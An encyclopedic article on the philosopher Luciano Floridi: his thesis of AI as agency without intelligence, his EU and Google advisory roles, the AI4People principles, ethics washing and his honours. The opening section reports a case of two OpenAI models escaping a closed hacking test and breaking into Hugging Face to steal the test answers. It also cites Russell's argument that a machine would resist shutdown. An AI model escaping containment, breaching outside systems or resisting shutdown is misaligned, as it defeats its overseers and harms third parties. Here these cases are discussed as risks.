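In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* This is consistent with Floridi's view, because proving a theorem is a task, and he had already listed "advanced maths" among the things machines do without understanding. But what would a machine have to do to change his mind, if it can solve this problem and still understand no more than a coffee pot?

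Probably no performance would convince Floridi that a machine is intelligent. He treats the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, like a driving test. Failing it shows that a machine is not intelligent, but passing does not show that it is. In 2015 he offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if by July 2018 a program had won the Loebner Prize's gold medal for passing the test. None did, and in 2022 he was still citing the machines' failure. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. By Floridi's standard this does not make GPT-4.5 intelligent, but he can no longer support his case by saying that machines fail the test.

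In the 2022 article, he says he would take ultraintelligence seriously if someone pointed to something in current or foreseeable computer science that made it even remotely plausible. That would require an explanation of how such a machine would work, which more impressive results alone would not provide.

Some findings could still count against the thesis. If researchers found that a language model represents what words refer to and reasons with those representations, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that it handles only form. Machines might also keep succeeding in places nobody has prepared for them, which would undermine enveloping as the explanation of their success. A robot that could cook in any stranger's kitchen would be a better test of this than mathematics, where every step of a formal proof follows fixed rules and software can check the result.

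The book also makes a conjecture that is easier to test, that generative AI is inherently fallible because a system has to trade certainty against scope. The Navier–Stokes proof is compatible with this, because the agents could search widely and make mistakes while a proof checker with one narrow task provided the certainty.

### Does a catastrophe need a machine that understands?

Some of Floridi's early critics were easy to answer. The Next Web (2016) replied to his Financial Times article by citing Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and warning of a "self-conscious machine". But more transistors do not obviously make anything conscious.

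A better argument does not depend on consciousness. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the same approach. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, treats Bostrom as Floridi's opposite on long-term AI risk. Designing a better AI system is a task like any other. If machines can prove theorems without understanding them, perhaps they can also improve AI without understanding it. An intelligence explosion would then not require intelligence in Floridi's sense.

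The AI researcher Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a capable machine with a badly chosen objective would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the objective once it was off. Floridi lists the book among those that popularised the fear of superintelligence. But PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* points out that both men define AI in terms of agency. Russell's argument depends on a machine acting effectively towards a goal, and Floridi already accepts that machines act effectively.

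Il Foglio's *Waiting for the AI Tartars* (2026) reports a small real case in which two OpenAI models in a closed test of hacking skills found an unknown vulnerability, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers.

In the 2022 article, Floridi answers that the serious risk is human misuse of technology. He writes, "We are and shall remain, for any foreseeable future, the problem". He also finds it unclear how a hostile superintelligence would ever develop from the ability to park a car.

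This covers criminals, careless companies and governments that deploy weapons too early. Arguably it covers the Hugging Face break-in too, since people designed the test and failed to contain the models. But it is an answer about who is to blame for a harmful action, and the critics are asking whether anyone could stop one in time. The break-in did not require anyone at OpenAI to want it. If machines become more capable and people do not get much better at containing them, the same thing could happen on a larger scale, and people would still be responsible, as Floridi says. So agency without intelligence is a good reason to doubt that machines will come to hate us or want to rule us, but it does not rule out a catastrophe.

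## Whom has he advised, and what honours has he received?

Floridi thinks that people, not machines, are responsible for what AI does. Since 2012 he has advised many of those people, mostly at the European Commission and Google. His advisory work has included principles that influenced EU law and a council that never met.

### The Onlife Manifesto

In 2012 the European Commission's department for the information society appointed Floridi to chair an expert group on how digital technology was changing European society. Its dozen or so members were mostly philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. They published *The Onlife Manifesto* in 2013, and Floridi edited a book around it in 2015. "Onlife" is his word for a life in which it no longer makes sense to ask whether someone is online or offline.

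The group described four changes. The line between the real and the virtual was blurring, and so were the lines between humans, machines and nature. Information had gone from scarce to abundant, and interactions between things had come to matter more than the things themselves. The group thought policymakers still relied on older concepts, for example by looking for one person to hold responsible for something that many people and devices had done together. It also wanted societies to protect people's attention, which it considered finite and too valuable to treat only as something to sell.

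The manifesto contained no draft rules. Its clearest legacy is the word "onlife", which researchers in law, criminology and psychology have taken up.

### Google and the right to be forgotten

In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González. Google searches for his name brought up a 1998 newspaper notice about a property he co-owned, which had gone to auction over a debt. The newspaper could keep the notice online, but the court held that people can ask a search engine to stop showing links to such pages in searches for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. As Pacific Standard's *Google’s Philosopher* puts it, the ruling "passed the buck", because Google now had to weigh each person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page.

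In July 2014, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council* (2014) announced that Floridi had joined the council, where he was the only philosopher. In an interview with Judith Simon, who had been a member of the Onlife group, he supposed that Google had seen "a need for an ethical understanding of the issue" (Simon, 2014, *The ruling of the Right to be Forgotten was not ... a success*). The council held public meetings in seven European cities, with Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, taking part, and Floridi wrote about the meetings as they went along. After the one in Paris, *Google ethics tour* (Floridi, 2014) discussed whether a search engine should tell readers that it has removed a link.

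In its February 2015 report, the council recommended that Google consider the person's role in public life and the information's type, source and age. A politician would therefore have a weaker claim than a private citizen. Most members thought that Google should remove links only from its European sites. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister, wanted removal worldwide, and Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, objected to making a private company the judge at all.

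This was already Google's policy, and the French data protection authority fined the company €100,000 for it in 2016. In 2019 the Court of Justice came closer to the council's view, ruling that EU law does not require worldwide removal, although Google must at least seriously discourage people in the EU from finding the links through its other sites. The same court was later less favourable to the position Floridi took in his 2017 paper on the right to an explanation.

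### Five principles for AI

In 2018 Atomium-EISMD, a Brussels non-profit that brings together universities, media and businesses, launched AI4People to work out what a "good AI society" would need. Floridi chaired its scientific committee. That November he and twelve co-authors published a framework in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They took 47 principles from six existing documents and reduced them to five:

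- **Beneficence:** AI should benefit people and the planet.
- **Non-maleficence:** It should not cause harm, for example by invading people's privacy.
- **Autonomy:** People should choose which decisions to hand to machines, and be able to take them back.
- **Justice:** AI should not discriminate, and people should share its benefits fairly.
- **Explicability:** People should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

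The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics. The fifth makes the others usable, since a person who cannot find out why a system refused them a loan cannot show that the refusal was unjust.

Floridi and Josh Cowls extended the comparison in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019) and again found that different organisations' principles overlapped heavily. But organisations can all endorse "justice" while disagreeing about what is just. Brent Mittelstadt, Floridi's colleague at Oxford, argued in 2019 that borrowing from medicine was risky for another reason. Doctors share the aim of patient health, have long professional experience of applying their principles, and face legal penalties for breaking them, whereas AI developers had little of this.

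The framework also came with 20 recommendations, which get less attention than the principles. Some involve concrete measures, such as creating an EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, much as regulators do with medicines.

### The Commission's expert group

The European Commission appointed Floridi to its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group's draft guidelines that December used all five AI4People principles. The final version, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, came out in April 2019. It dropped beneficence and turned the other four principles into seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and accountability.

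The non-binding preamble of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cites the guidelines and their seven requirements. Several of the requirements also became legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. These systems must, for example, have human oversight and meet standards for data quality and accuracy. AI4People can therefore be linked to the Act, but only indirectly, through a group of 52 people and several years of legislative bargaining. The Act's central idea, stricter rules for riskier uses, does not come from the five principles. An impact case study in the 2021 REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, lists the AI4People article among its supporting research. Universities write these studies partly to win funding, so they are weak evidence of how much the research mattered.

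Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group that wrote the guidelines, was one of their sharpest critics. On the day they appeared, he published an article in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel called *Ethics washing made in Europe*, in which he complained that industry had far too much influence and that only four of the group's members were ethicists. He and a colleague had spent months drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members objected, and the final text called these uses "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger considered the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best of their kind in the world.

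### Nine days on Google's ethics council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a second council with a wider remit, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including Floridi. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, expected them to meet four times that year, discuss problems such as facial recognition and publish a report. Floridi's college, Exeter College, Oxford, also announced his appointment in *Professor Floridi appointed to Google’s Advanced Technology External Advisory Council*.

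Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Google employees objected to her statements about transgender people and to the foundation's positions on immigration and climate change. Almost 2,500 of them signed a petition to remove her, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019), and the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, one of the eight members, turned down his place.

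Floridi had not known in advance who the other members would be. City A.M.'s *Google scraps AI ethics board after just a week* reports that he responded on Facebook. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes more of his post, in which he calls asking for James's advice "a grave error" and writes that he has personally recommended that Google remove her. But he did not resign. He wrote on his blog that he was "not convinced that resigning before even trying is the best course of action", though it might become the only solution if he made no difference.

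Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, so it gave no advice. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the council who, like Floridi, had defended staying, had expected Google either to stand by its choice or to correct it. She wrote afterwards that "the people who called me naive were right".

### Other seats

Floridi was also a member of the ethics advisory group that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, ran from 2016 to 2018. He chaired the Alan Turing Institute's data ethics group from 2017 to 2020, and in 2018 the British government appointed him to the first board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In Italy, he has been president of the Fondazione Leonardo, the cultural foundation of the defence company Leonardo.

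He also writes that he has "worked closely" with the House of Lords, the Cabinet Office, the UK's Information Commissioner and the German Ethics Council, and with Cisco, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Tencent. "Worked closely" could mean anything from a long consultancy to a single day of giving evidence, so none of these should count as an appointment unless another source confirms it.

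### Do friendly ethicists delay regulation?

Critics such as Ben Wagner, who wrote about ethics as an "escape from regulation" in 2018, worry that a company expecting new laws can publish a set of principles, invite respected academics to advise it, and then tell legislators that it is dealing with the problem. They also worry that nobody can enforce the principles, and that the company chooses the advisers, decides what they see and can dismiss them. The advisers may be honest and still help the company, because it benefits from their reputation.

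Google picked the members of its ethics council, ATEAC, and shut it down without consulting them in public. Most proposals for a replacement would have taken some of that control away from the company. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports a call for binding principles and external oversight. Kelsey Piper of Vox suggested that a better board would publish specific recommendations and that Google should say whether it had followed them, and why. For *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked a panel of experts what the company should do next.

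Floridi's most direct answer came seven weeks after the council closed. In Floridi (2019), *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, he describes five ways of behaving unethically under cover of ethics:

- **Shopping:** An organisation picks whichever principles justify what it already does. With so many sets of principles available, this is easy.
- **Bluewashing:** It makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures in order to look more ethical than it is. This is the digital version of greenwashing.
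- **Lobbying:** It uses ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good legislation.
- **Dumping:** It does research in another country that would be unacceptable at home, then brings back the results.
- **Shirking:** It does less and less ethical work where it expects little return from it.

Floridi accepts much of the criticism, and what he calls "lobbying" is almost exactly Wagner's complaint. He thinks the abuse of ethics is a reason to do it properly, with public standards and good laws, rather than give it up. He distinguishes "hard" ethics, which helps people decide what the law should be, from "soft" ethics, which concerns what organisations should do beyond what the law requires. On this account, soft ethics cannot replace law because it only begins once good law exists. In a 2021 article, *The End of an Era*, he argued that the digital industry had largely wasted its chance to regulate itself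 and that legislators should take over.

The European record partly supports him. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines, so voluntary principles did not prevent a law, though nobody can know whether they delayed one. The Act also bans social scoring, one of the red lines that the expert group had softened. It does not ban autonomous weapons, since it excludes military uses.

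His five risks all concern what organisations do, but the critics also question the advisers. Companies including Google had funded his research at Oxford while he sat on expert bodies whose advice affected them. People who rely on his advice should know about this funding, although it does not show that his views changed, and he criticised Google publicly when he thought it was wrong. He is not the best judge of whether the money matters. Nor is he the best judge of his own test for staying on ATEAC, whether he made a positive difference, because an adviser usually has to rely on the company's account of what it would have done otherwise.

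### Academic and national honours

Most of Floridi's academic prizes come from the field he helped to define.

| Honour | Year | Who chose him | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barwise Prize | 2009 | American Philosophical Association | Long-term contributions to philosophy and computing |
| Gauss professorship | 2009 | Göttingen Academy of Sciences | Distinguished research, usually in mathematics or physics |
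| Covey Award | 2012 | International Association for Computing and Philosophy | A senior scholar's research on computing and philosophy |
| Weizenbaum Award | 2013 | International Society for Ethics and Information Technology | Contributions to information and computer ethics |

The Covey and Weizenbaum awards come from small societies whose members know Floridi's work well. They are good judges of it, but they already agree that the subject is important. Floridi was also president of the association that gives the Covey Award until 2010, two years before he won it. The Gauss professorship is better evidence of his standing outside the field. According to the University of Oxford's staff profile, he was the first philosopher to hold it.

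Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, made Floridi a Knight Grand Cross of the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic by special decree, for his work on the philosophy and ethics of information. This is the top ordinary rank of Italy's senior order, below only a version with a collar that usually goes to heads of state, though biographies often call it the country's highest honour. Some sources date the award to 2022, while Floridi gives 2023. Oxford had announced it by mid-February 2023, so the decree was probably issued in late 2022 and announced early the next year.

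### The Premio Strega

Floridi won the international award in the non-fiction section of the Strega, Italy's best-known literary prize. The organisers added the section in 2025 and announced his win in June 2026, and he received the award in Rome on 18 November.

The committee that promotes the prize chose Floridi for his award directly, whereas a jury votes on the main non-fiction prize. The historian Miguel Gotor won the main prize that evening with 31 of 53 votes for a book about a political murder, according to Sky TG24's *Premio Strega Saggistica, vince Miguel Gotor* (2026).

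The organisers' announcement of the award, in AISE's *premio strega saggistica*, describes "a special recognition" for Floridi as the author of *La differenza fondamentale*, his book on AI as agency without intelligence, and *Il nodo etico*. It also praises "other earlier works", so the award is for his work as a whole, prompted by two recent Italian editions. Zazoom's *Filosofia per un'IA davvero umana Luciano Floridi* (2026) reproduces part of a newspaper interview that instead links the award to *La differenza fondamentale*. The year before, the committee had honoured the American historian Anne Applebaum for a single book.

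The choice is also slightly odd, because Floridi is Italian as well as a British citizen. Taobuk is the festival that helps to run the prize, and its *Premio Strega for Non-Fiction Writing* describes the international award as one for a non-Italian author translated into Italian. Floridi did write *La differenza fondamentale* in English, and he told the newspaper that the credit belonged to his translator, Massimo Durante.

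### Is he the most cited philosopher in the world?

John (2026) reports in *With “The Murder of Piersanti Mattarella” Miguel Gotor wins the Strega Non-Fiction Award* that Floridi was introduced at the awards ceremony as "the most cited philosopher in the world". He is very often described this way, and the description goes back at least to 2020 figures from Scopus, Elsevier's database of academic publications, which put him first among living philosophers. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, published a ranking from Scopus data in November 2021.

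The best-known ranking based on Scopus is the list that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues produce with Elsevier, with a new edition in October 2026. It combines six numbers for each researcher:

- total citations
- the h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each
- an adjusted h-index, in which a paper with n authors counts as 1/n of a paper
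- citations to papers the researcher wrote alone
- citations to papers where the researcher is the only or first author
- citations to papers where the researcher is the only, first or last author

Each number x becomes ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + m), where m is the highest value for any researcher in the database. The score is the sum of the six results, so its maximum is 6. The logarithms keep one very large number from dominating the score.

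This is fairer than a raw count, but it still favours someone who leads a team over a philosopher who writes one careful article a year alone and has far fewer chances to be cited. Floridi is the first of thirteen authors on the AI4People article, so every citation of it counts in full towards three of the six numbers. He is the last of five authors on the copyleft paper, so its citations count in full towards two of them.

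The list assigns researchers to fields mainly by the journals they publish in, so Floridi can rank as a philosopher even though many of his citations come from computer scientists, lawyers and doctors. A Kant scholar in the same ranking has few readers outside philosophy. A philosopher who publishes mostly in psychology or politics journals may be listed under another field.

Scopus also covers journals much better than books, and much of the most influential philosophy is in books. Google Scholar, which counts more kinds of publication, records tens of thousands of citations for Judith Butler's *Gender Trouble* alone. So no one can check a "most cited" claim without knowing which database, year and definition of "philosopher" it is based on.

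Even then, his score measures how often other researchers cite his work, not what they think of it. An article that cites the five principles to reject them raises it as much as one that adopts them.
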